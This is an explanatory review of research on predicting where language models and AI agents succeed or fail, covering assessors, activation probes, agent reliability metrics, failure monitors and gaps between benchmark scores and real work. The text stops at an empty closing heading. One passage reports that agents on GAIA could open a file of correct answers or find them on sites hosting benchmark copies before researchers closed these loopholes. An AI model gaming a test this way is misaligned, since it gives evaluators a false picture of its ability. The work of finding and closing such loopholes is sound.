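Many tasks have no single right answer, so evaluators often use a language model as a judge. Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *RPRA*, had 11 models predict, before answering a question, whether a judge would grade their answer "great", "ok" or "bad". The aim was to let a small model on a phone answer the questions it can handle and pass the others to a larger model. The questions came from five datasets covering medicine, factual knowledge, competition maths, scientific programming and university-level exams.

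Without help, the small models typically predicted their grades no better than guessing, while reasoning models often did better. Ashley and colleagues then gave each model a report card with the grade it had most often received on each dataset and exam subject. This raised the prediction accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, by an average of 55 percentage points. The gain was 37 points for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B and 8 points for GPT OSS 120B. Accuracy fell by 10 points for MobileLLM, the smallest model. Training models to predict their grades, instead of giving them a report card, raised accuracy by an average of 52 points for Llama 3.2 1B and 7 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

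A model's predictions can become much more accurate even if it can't pick out the questions it will fail. Suppose a small model gets "bad" on 95 of 100 competition maths problems. If its report card includes this result, the model can predict "bad" every time and be right 95% of the time without being able to identify the five problems it will solve. Ashley and colleagues found that trained models predicted best where the grades were most concentrated, which fits this explanation. The report cards covered the same five datasets as the test questions, so the experiment doesn't show how well report cards work on new tasks.

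The predictions also can't be better than the judge that grades the answers, which for Ashley and colleagues was Llama 3.3 70B. Their methods often failed to help on the programming dataset, and they suspect that Llama wasn't good enough to grade the answers there.

### Signals inside the model

Someone who runs an open model on their own computers can also use its *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a question. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to predict success from the activations just before a model starts to answer. For the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 on maths questions, compared with 0.64 for a predictor based on the question's words and 0.61 for one based on its length.

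The probes worked less well when a model reasoned for longer. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B at three reasoning levels, taking the most common of five answers each time.

| Reasoning level | Accuracy | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, non-linear probe | AUROC, words in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
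| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

Extra reasoning raised accuracy by about five points but brought the linear probe much closer to chance. This could be because the outcome depends more on what the model works out after the probe makes its prediction. The non-linear probe recovered most of the loss at the high reasoning level, but its uneven results suggest that the estimates are noisy. Each AUROC is an average over three sets of questions, and one set, the 2025 AIME competition, has only 30 problems.

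Lugoloobi and colleagues still found the probes useful for sending each question to a model likely to solve it at low cost. On the MATH benchmark, this routing matched the accuracy of the best single model and cost up to 70% less.

Another option is to let the model begin and stop it early if it seems likely to fail. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe after the first 48 tokens of reasoning, on 412 answers that had passed a filter meant to exclude any that had already stated a conclusion. The AUROC was 0.758, but this figure is imprecise because only 45 of the answers were wrong. The filter also missed 15 answers that had already stated a conclusion in a format it did not detect.

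### How well people predict success

Most users have neither an assessor nor access to activations. They try a system on a few questions and use the results to decide what else to trust it with. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of such judgments across 79 tasks. People generalized in consistent ways that a computer model could predict, but language models didn't always succeed where people expected them to. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them.

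For example, suppose people give each of two models only the 50 questions out of 100 that look safest. Model M would get 90 of the 100 right, but eight of its ten errors are among those 50. Model N would get only 80 right, but just two of its 20 errors are among them. M is therefore right on 84% of the questions people give it, and N on 96%. This is more likely to matter when the stakes are high, because people then use a model only where they feel confident, and errors on those questions do the most damage. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* adds that the mismatch between people's expectations and a model's performance can also make users underconfident, so they may avoid a model where it would work.

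One reason for the mismatch is that people expect a system that solves hard problems to solve easy ones too. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2024 *Nature* paper by Zhou and others, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, as evidence that this expectation can be wrong, even within one subject. Zhou and others also found that people's predictions become unreliable as systems become more capable.

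Lugoloobi and colleagues found a similar gap in a newer model, using about 4,000 maths competition problems with known results from school students. They trained a probe to predict how hard each problem would be for GPT-OSS-20B. As the model reasoned for longer, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the difficulty for students fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. At every reasoning level, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the students' results did. A teacher who judged the risk of an error by how hard a problem is for students would therefore predict less accurately as the model improved. This evidence comes from one fairly small model and one kind of problem.

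A public forecasting game gives a more direct measure of how well people predict. Carlini (2023), in *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, asked players for the probability that GPT-4 would answer each of 28 questions correctly. The game scores players by *log loss*:

log loss = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

A player who always answers 50% has a loss of 0.69. On Carlini's results page, the players' average loss is above 0.69 on 26 of the 28 questions, and the mean over all 28 is 1.40. The two exceptions are a question about the capital of France and a standard calculus problem.

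Pacchiardi and colleagues nevertheless describe people in this game as slightly better than random guessing. Both can be true if players were overconfident. Someone who picks the right outcome 60% of the time but always claims to be 95% sure has an average loss of 1.23. Claiming to be 60% sure would reduce it to 0.67. A few players who were certain and wrong can also raise the average a lot, since a single answer can have a loss of up to 6.9.

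The game may make people look worse at prediction than they are in ordinary use, because Carlini invited readers to send in questions that reveal surprising strengths or weaknesses. The existing questions include drawing with text characters and finding the best move in tic-tac-toe. They are about GPT-4 as it was at launch, and Carlini warns players that newer models probably behave very differently. Vafa and colleagues' results are from 2024 at the latest, so neither study shows how well people predict today's systems.

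### What a benchmark report could include

An average score is little help in making any of these predictions. Pacchiardi and colleagues published each model's result on every question, following a 2023 recommendation in *Science* by Burnell and others. Such *instance-level results* let others build assessors without paying to run the models again, but they are still hard to find for leading systems. Most of PredictaBoard's data came from a public leaderboard of open models, and GPT-4o was its only commercial model.

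Averages for each subject are easier to publish but can mislead. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested how well models estimate probabilities for individual cases, and found that their performance varied greatly between tasks based on the same dataset. A model that predicts one fact about a group of people well may therefore predict another badly. The models' ratings of their own skill, based on a description of the task, were also a comparatively unreliable guide to their performance.

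The experiments suggest that a report should contain at least the following:

| What to publish | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| The answer and score for every run on every instance | Train an assessor, or reweight the results for their own mix of cases |
| The prompt and the reasoning level | Check whether the results apply to the way they will run the system |
| The accepted share at several error tolerances, and the assessor used | Estimate how much work the system can do without a human check |
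| Failures on instances that looked easy | Correct their own ideas about where the system is safe |

Publishing the questions makes contamination more likely. An evaluator could instead keep the text secret and publish the scores and demand ratings for each question. Readers could still train an assessor on the ratings, but they couldn't check the questions for faults or try other features. Releasing half of the questions in full would let readers do both with that half, but the secret test would be smaller.

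More information doesn't necessarily help people predict better. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and others in which explanations from a language model did not help people judge reliably whether its answers were correct. An evaluator could test an evaluation report by giving it to one group of people and only the average score to another, then asking both groups to predict the system's results on questions held back from the report. If the first group's Brier score is no better than the second's, the report hasn't helped its readers predict where the system will fail.

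## Repeated runs, changed conditions and early signs of failure in AI agents

An agent can fail at more points than a system that only answers a question. To handle an invoice, it might open the file, look up the order, compare the prices and record the payment, and a mistake at any step can spoil the result. Small error rates build up, as they do in a question made up of many additions. Over 20 independent steps, a success rate of 98% per step gives 67% for the whole job, and 99% gives 82%. A small error in estimating the success rate per step can therefore become a large error in the forecast for the whole job. This calculation is only a rough guide, because agents sometimes notice and fix their own mistakes.

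Chance also has more opportunities to affect the result. An agent that words one search query differently may find a different web page and then follow a different plan. The result also depends on components other than the language model. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current and a technician follows it, although no single component seems to have failed. Pan and colleagues argue that test results apply only to the exact configuration tested, so a developer who changes a prompt, model or tool should retest the affected parts.

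### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents behave when they repeat a task or face slightly different conditions. It covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, and uses two benchmarks. The first is the 165-question validation set of GAIA, which requires web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The second consists of 26 of the 50 tasks in the airline section of τ-bench, the customer service test. The study excluded the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times.

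| Dimension | What the twelve metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same types of action, the same order of actions, and similar costs |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, data formats change, or users word the request differently |
| Predictability | The calibration, discrimination and Brier score of the agent's stated confidence |
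| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how harmful the violations are |

Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. It leaves out safety, because an average could hide rare but serious violations.

### Consistency across runs

Outcome consistency depends on *pₜ*, the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task *t*. With *T* tasks,

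outcome consistency = (1 ÷ T) × Σₜ (2pₜ − 1)²

A task contributes 0 if the agent succeeds half the time, 0.8² (0.64) if it succeeds 90% of the time, and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the agent succeeds often.

The two invoice readers both have 80% accuracy. System A always fails on the same invoices, so its outcome consistency is 1. If System B has an 80% chance of reading each invoice correctly, its outcome consistency is 0.36. In five attempts at each invoice, A would succeed every time on 80% of invoices, and B on 33%.

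The formula is equivalent to 1 − 4W, where W is the average within-question variance, the part of the variance that comes from repeated runs. Someone who knew the true success rate on every task, but not how the next run would turn out, would have an expected Brier score of W, so the best possible score was 0.16 for System B and 0 for System A.

Running each task five times makes agents look more consistent than they are. A task with a true success rate of 50% should contribute 0 to the outcome consistency score, but five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, and its expected contribution is 0.2. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task on which the runs disagreed at all, so the outcome consistency figures in the preprint are too low.

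With the corrected formula, the 15 agents' outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87 across the two benchmarks. Agents repeated the types of action they took more consistently (0.77 to 0.90) than the order of those actions (0.58 to 0.78). These scores may overstate the agents' consistency, because Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero for all models that allowed it, which removed most of the deliberate randomness. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences and the load on the companies' servers.

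### Reworded requests, new formats and broken tools

To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues divided an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy, with a maximum score of 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. They made three kinds of change:

- **Wording.** GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
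- **Environment.** The data had different field names and formats. For example, "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and 14:00 became 2:00 PM.
- **Tool faults.** Each call to a tool had a 20% chance of triggering a fault, such as a timeout or a server error.

Twelve of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 with tool faults, while scores with reworded requests ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures but have trouble with rewording.

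The fault test may have been mild. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so the agent would receive an error on about 2% of its calls. The wording test may have been too harsh. The researchers describe filtering the rewritten tasks only by format and length, so some rewrites may have lost details the agent needed.

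A robustness score of 1 also doesn't mean that the same tasks succeed, since new failures and new successes can cancel out.

### Whether agents know when they have failed

After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its result from 0 to 100. Unlike an assessor that sees only the question, the agent could review the whole run, including any errors. Calibration was clearly better in newer models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but not on GAIA.

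Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows that the most accurate agent can have less reliable confidence estimates than a less accurate one. The most accurate agent solved 79.2% of the tasks, but its confidence had an AUROC of only 0.57. Its Brier score was 0.20, worse than the 0.16 it would have scored by stating its average success rate every time. Another agent solved only 68.5% of the tasks, but had an AUROC of 0.80 and a calibration error of 0.03. An office that can check some of the work might prefer the second agent, because its confidence helps identify which jobs to check.

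The most accurate agent's poor Brier score wasn't mainly due to random variation between runs. Its outcome consistency of 0.84 implies a W of 0.04, or 0.05 after allowing for the small number of runs. Predicting the agent's true success rate on each task would therefore have given a Brier score of about 0.05 instead of 0.20.

### Whether reliability lags behind accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. They also describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy. Both claims can be tested against the tracker's figures for the 15 agents.

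| Metric | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.92 |
| Calibration | 0.91 |
| Share of tasks without a rule violation | 0.83 |
| Discrimination | 0.53 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.43 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.12 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.05 |

More accurate agents clearly had higher overall reliability, but by one comparison reliability improved more slowly than accuracy. Between the least and the most accurate agent, the error rate fell by about three quarters, from 83% to 20%, while the gap between overall reliability and a perfect score fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15. The size of this lag depends on which metrics go into the reliability score and how much weight each one gets.

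Part of the link with accuracy is automatic. If an agent always reports 95% confidence but succeeds 20% of the time, its calibration error is 0.75. If a new version succeeds 80% of the time and still always reports 95%, the error falls to 0.15 and the Brier score improves too, but the agent is no better at recognizing its mistakes. Consistency is also easier when accuracy is very high or very low. The least accurate agent, which solved 16.7% of tasks, had the fifth-highest outcome consistency because it failed most tasks every time.

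The lower half of the table therefore gives the best support for the claim of a lag. With 15 agents, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be due to chance, so there is no clear evidence that more accurate agents were more consistent or coped better with rewording. On GAIA alone, the correlation between accuracy and discrimination was about −0.3, so a buyer can't assume that a more accurate agent will be better at flagging its own failures.

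The evidence covers only two benchmarks, and 26 airline tasks are too few for precise estimates, since an agent that fails 20% of them fails only about five. None of the models is newer than May 2026, so the results may not hold for today's strongest systems.

### How the test setup changes the result

The same model can succeed or fail at a task depending on the software around it. For example, a model might solve every task in a test with a setup adapted to it, but only three quarters of them with a standard setup.

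Both scores are correct, but they support different predictions. The adapted run shows that the model can solve the whole test with suitable support. A company that runs the model in a setup similar to the standard one should still expect failures. Neither score shows how much an adapted setup would help with the company's own tasks.

CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce published research from its code and data. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on it with a scaffold built on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code than with the leaderboard's own scaffold, especially after the researchers corrected some grading errors by hand. They then declared the benchmark solved. Anyone who had taken the result from the leaderboard's scaffold as the model's limit would have predicted many failures that the other scaffold avoided.

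A setup can also inflate scores. Before publishing their final results, Rabanser and colleagues found that agents on GAIA could open a file containing the correct answers or look them up on websites that host copies of the benchmark. They closed these loopholes and installed missing software whose absence had made agents fail every task involving an Excel spreadsheet. Such a failure would look perfectly predictable to an assessor, but it would disappear once someone fixed the setup.

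Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold per benchmark, so their consistency and robustness scores describe a model in one setup. A company could get a more relevant estimate by running a sample of its own tasks several times in the setup it plans to use.

### Predicting failure while an agent is working

An agent can use a lot of time and computing power before anyone knows it has failed. Researchers have built monitors that read the first steps of a run and estimate the risk of failure, so a user can stop or restart it. Reported AUROCs for these monitors are often between 0.85 and 0.94. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one.

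*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a predictor can reach such a figure without looking at the run. In one example, an agent attempted two programming tasks from the Django project ten times each, and the predictor gave every run its task's overall failure rate.

| Task | Successful runs | Failed runs | Risk score for every run |
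|---|---|---|---|
| django-10914 | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| django-10973 | 1 | 9 | 0.9 |

Pairing each of the ten successes with each of the ten failures gives 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the success comes from the easy task and the failure from the hard one, so the predictor orders them correctly. In one pair the tasks are reversed, so it orders them incorrectly. The remaining 18 pairs compare runs of the same task and are ties, which count as half each. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) ÷ 100, or 0.90. But within either task it is 0.5, because the predictor gives every run of that task the same score.

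With *w* for the share of pairs that come from the same model and task,

pooled AUROC = w × AUROC within tasks + (1 − w) × AUROC across tasks

In the example, *w* is 0.18. In a large benchmark it is tiny, because most pairs compare different tasks. In the data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, more than 99.93% of pairs compared different tasks or different models. A monitor's pooled AUROC therefore barely measures how well it can tell a good run from a bad run of the same task.

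They measured this directly on several collections of repeated runs. The largest has about 80,000 runs of coding tasks by three of Meta's Llama 3 models. The predictors learned from text and simple features, such as error messages and repeated actions.

| What the predictor knows | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within the same model and task |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
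| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Failure rate in other runs, nothing about this run | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Some predictive skill remains, and it grows as the run goes on. Among runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten, so the increase isn't explained by short runs dropping out of the later rows.

The signal was weaker for more capable agents. Across 17 models in another collection, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. For a larger Qwen model, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 even after 20 turns. Probes of two models' internal activations did little better, averaging 0.51. The signal may be weaker because the strongest agents make fewer obvious early mistakes, but the models also differ in other ways, so the cause is uncertain.

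Some published results also use information that a live monitor wouldn't have. One method tested its predictions a quarter of the way through each run, but nobody knows when a run is a quarter finished until it ends. In a reconstruction of that method, predicting at that point gave an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.57 when predicting after a fixed number of turns.

### Whether early warnings save work

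Recognizing hard tasks helps in deciding which jobs to give an agent. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs with a limited token budget. With two million tokens, the agent solved 53 of 500 tasks when it took them in order, and about 167 when they were ranked by another model's success rate and by token use. The method needs past results on the same tasks, or a good estimate of their difficulty, and the researchers also assumed they knew each task's average token use.

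Stopping runs early didn't help. Adding a monitor to a similar policy lowered the result by 0.6 to 4.2 tasks out of 250, depending on the budget, though none of these changes was statistically clear. A false alarm stops a run that would have succeeded, and the agent must then use more tokens to try again. In simulations on the same tasks, a monitor needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 to improve the result, but the early monitors in the study reached only 0.50 to 0.55. The required accuracy depends on the tasks and the budget, and results from replaying old runs may not hold when a monitor intervenes in live ones.

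### Hard issues, weak models and bad runs

A monitor can also look accurate by recognizing which model is working. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) examined seven recent models that had each attempted the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified once. They trained predictors on the text of the runs, without the issue description or the model's name, and tested them on runs still going after 20 steps.

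The predictors had a pooled AUROC of about 0.62, while a score based only on how many of 16 other models had failed on the same issue reached 0.92. When Shi and Assunção compared different models' runs on the same issue, the predictors had an AUROC of about 0.60, while using each model's overall failure rate gave 0.72.

The predictors' accuracy depended on which model had failed. They ranked the runs correctly about 68% of the time when the generally weaker model had failed and the stronger one had succeeded, but only 42% of the time when the stronger model had failed and the weaker one had succeeded. A predictor that had detected what went wrong in the run should do better than chance in both cases, so these predictors had mostly learned to recognize the weaker models. Adding their scores to the issue's difficulty and the model's identity did not measurably improve the predictions.

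The cause of a failure determines what to do about it. If the issue is too hard for any model, the user should stop or ask a person. If the model is too weak, a stronger one may succeed. Retrying the same model makes sense only after a *bad run*, in which the model fails at something it can usually do.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy issues and solves 90% of them, then attempts 100 hard issues and solves 10%. It fails 10 easy issues and 90 hard ones. A monitor that detects difficulty will flag the 90 failures on hard issues, and retrying all of them will fix about nine. The monitor won't flag the 10 failures on easy issues, although retrying those would also fix about nine, with a ninth as many retries.

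Bad runs are common enough to make retries worthwhile. In a separate set of repeated runs of two older Llama models, Shi and Assunção attributed 42% of the variation in outcomes to differences between runs and 53% to the difficulty of the issue. Only 4.6% came from one model being especially good at particular issues, so choosing a different model for each issue would help little. The share due to differences between runs may be smaller for stronger agents. It is about 30% for the most accurate agent on GAIA, estimated from that agent's outcome consistency.

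The two studies of failure prediction share an author, and most of their data comes from coding tasks. A monitor that reads test results late in a run might do better, as might one trained to compare runs of the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tried training on such comparisons with the Llama 3 data, but the within-task AUROC after five turns was still only 0.55.

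## How benchmark scores compare with results in real work

Most of the predictors described so far forecast benchmark results. A coding agent counted as successful if its code passed the benchmark's tests, whether or not a programmer would have kept it. To find out whether a benchmark predicts results in real work, researchers must measure an outcome that people care about, such as accepted code or a correct medical decision, and compare it with the score.

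When a test score is used to predict results in real work, the size of the gap between them matters less than whether it stays the same from one system to the next. Suppose three systems score 60%, 70% and 80% on an invoice test, then handle 40%, 50% and 60% of an office's real invoices correctly. The test overstates every result by 20 points, so the office can subtract 20 from the next system's score and get a good forecast. If the real results were 50%, 40% and 60%, the average gap would still be 20 points, but subtracting it would give a forecast that is wrong by 10 points for two of the three systems.

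A gap between a score and a real result can have several causes:

| Cause | Example at the accounting office |
|---|---|
| Grading | The test accepts the right amount even if the system books it to the wrong account |
| Task selection | The test contains no invoices in foreign currencies |
| Human interaction | A clerk leaves out a detail the system needs, or ignores its correct answer |
| Missing feedback | The test allows one attempt, but a clerk would send a faulty entry back for correction |

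Missing feedback usually makes a system look worse than it would be in use, while the other causes usually make it look better. A study can isolate one cause by changing only one thing.

### Code that passes the tests but fails review

In a study published in March 2026, METR changed only how solutions to SWE-bench Verified were graded. Four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's issues. The maintainers worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

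Maintainers don't always agree about what counts as good code, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted into their code. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. This is the same correction for grading errors used for System F, here assuming that maintainers wrongly reject 32% of good patches and never accept a bad one.

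Across the five models, 56% of attempts passed the tests, but maintainers would have merged only about 21%, a gap of 35 points. After the adjustment, METR puts the gap at 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. That standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which is based on only 47 human patches and has a 95% interval of 54% to 80%. That interval would put the gap between about 17 and 30 points. Even at the low end, the test score overstated how many patches the projects would accept.

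Some of the rejected patches did not fix the reported problem or broke other code, so the benchmark's tests were too lenient. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 issues and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of Opus 4's patches. Much of the improvement came from patches that passed the tests but were still too poor in quality to merge.

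The gap also differed between models with similar scores. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality. Subtracting 24 points from every score would therefore not reliably predict a particular model's results.

Acceptance also seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance improved faster than test scores. The study is therefore weak evidence that the gap is growing.

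METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 27 issues and found only one where acceptable code had failed the tests. OpenAI found many more such cases when it audited the benchmark, but it examined tasks that a strong model often failed.

The 24-point gap in METR's study applies to first drafts, because each model had only one attempt. Human contributors usually revise a patch after a reviewer's comments, and the study did not test how many of the rejected patches the models could have fixed after one round of comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so the gap may be different for current ones.

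### User ratings of coding agents

Maintainers judged finished code, but people who work with an agent also have to explain what they want and respond to what it does. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) asked users of the open-source coding agent OpenHands to rate its work from one to five stars each time it stopped. The study covers over 36,000 sessions by 15,000 people, though users rated only about 5% of them.

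The platform assigned a language model to each new conversation at random. One test compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4, and a later one compared Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-5. Chen and colleagues sorted the conversations into seven kinds of task and matched each kind with a benchmark. The table gives the change in percent from the first model to the second.

| Task | Claude 3.7 to Claude 4: ratings | Benchmark | Claude 4 to GPT-5: ratings | Benchmark |
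|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | +24 | +23 | +4 | +22 |
| Repairing automatic build checks | +20 | −4 | +24 | +29 |
| Fixing issues in existing code | +16 | +12 | +8 | +2 |
| Fixing vaguely described issues | +14 | +10 | −6 | +16 |
| Research | +12 | 0 | −8 | +15 |
| Administrative tasks | +4 | +2 | −5 | −1 |
| Writing a program from scratch | +1 | −6 | −18 | +19 |

For the first upgrade, Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.66 between changes in benchmark scores and changes in ratings, so ratings tended to rise most where benchmark scores did. For the second, they report a weak negative correlation, −0.11 in their text and −0.18 in their table, but the seven pairs of figures they publish give a correlation of about +0.30. With only seven pairs, a correlation of 0.66 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.9, so the data can't show that benchmarks predicted ratings for one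 upgrade but not for the other.

Overall user ratings provide better evidence of a mismatch between benchmark scores and user preference. GPT-5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but its overall user ratings were 7.8% lower. Conversations with GPT-5 also contained 32% fewer user messages and 16% fewer code uploads, which Chen and colleagues interpret as users giving up earlier. Ratings for single tasks are much less certain because some tasks have as few as 35.

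The cause of the mismatch is unclear. In the benchmarks, an agent gets a complete description and works alone, while users add information as they go, so human interaction may explain part of it. But the users' tasks also differed from the benchmark tasks, and users may value different qualities from those a test measures. Ratings correlated at only about 0.1 with whether the agent's code was saved or uploaded to the project.

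Because so few users gave ratings, Chen and colleagues trained a predictor to estimate the missing ones and combined both kinds of data:

estimate = mean rating + λ × (mean prediction for unrated sessions − mean prediction for rated sessions)

Suppose the rated sessions average 4.0 stars, while the predicted ratings average 3.9 for those sessions and 3.7 for the unrated ones. If λ, the weight on the predictions, is 1, the estimate is 3.8 stars. The method relies on rated sessions being typical of all sessions, but users who gave ratings also sent more messages.

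Chen and colleagues report that adding predicted ratings for unrated sessions narrowed their confidence intervals by nearly 40% on average, which is surprisingly large. Even with unlimited unrated sessions, the interval can shrink only to √(1 − r²) of its original width, where r is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings. Their predictor had an r of 0.29, which would narrow the interval by at most about 4%. Until other researchers explain the difference, the wider intervals from real ratings alone are safer to use.

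### Medical decisions by the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of human interaction by giving the same medical scenarios to language models alone and to people using those models. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the best course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might indicate.

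The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Each group gave 600 responses. For comparison, the researchers also had a language model play the patient and consult the same three models.

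| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | About 47% | No significant difference from people using the models |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models. If a third of the model users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The models were far better than the public at giving correct answers, but using them made people worse at naming the condition and no better at deciding what to do.

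Information was lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with users, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary details, and only seven of those 16 users added more symptoms later. Users then often failed to pick out the correct suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the conditions in users' final answers were correct only slightly more often.

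The models also responded inconsistently. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues checked whether standard tests could have predicted these failures. They chose 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. A model's scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well people using it did on the matching scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

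Simulated patients were not much better at predicting how real people did. When their score for choosing the course of action was ten points higher in one scenario than in another, real people's score was only two to three points higher. Their scores for naming conditions had no relationship to real people's scores. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did.

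The gap changed from scenario to scenario, so neither test can be corrected by subtracting a fixed amount. However, the models date from 2024, and a newer one might ask patients better questions. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, so real patients may behave differently.

### Whether AI speeds up programmers

A productivity trial measures how long people take to finish a job with and without AI. In METR's first trial, which used tools from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The result surprised many experts, including METR's staff, because the best models of the time could already solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

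That trial is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) began a second one in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly selected which ones they could use AI for. Among the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks with AI took an estimated 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

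METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Suppose AI halves the time needed for half of a developer's work and saves nothing on the rest, so the true saving is 25%. If the developer enters only tasks on which AI saves nothing, the trial will show no saving. Reweighting can't correct this, because the trial has no data on the missing tasks.

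The outcome was also hard to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. Others produced code of different quality with and without AI. METR thinks developers probably worked faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis on a forum, estimates a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions chosen to favor a high figure.

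These trials can't show whether higher benchmark scores lead to larger time savings. That would require a trial in which the same developers do the same kinds of task with several models that have different scores.

### Benchmarks built from real jobs

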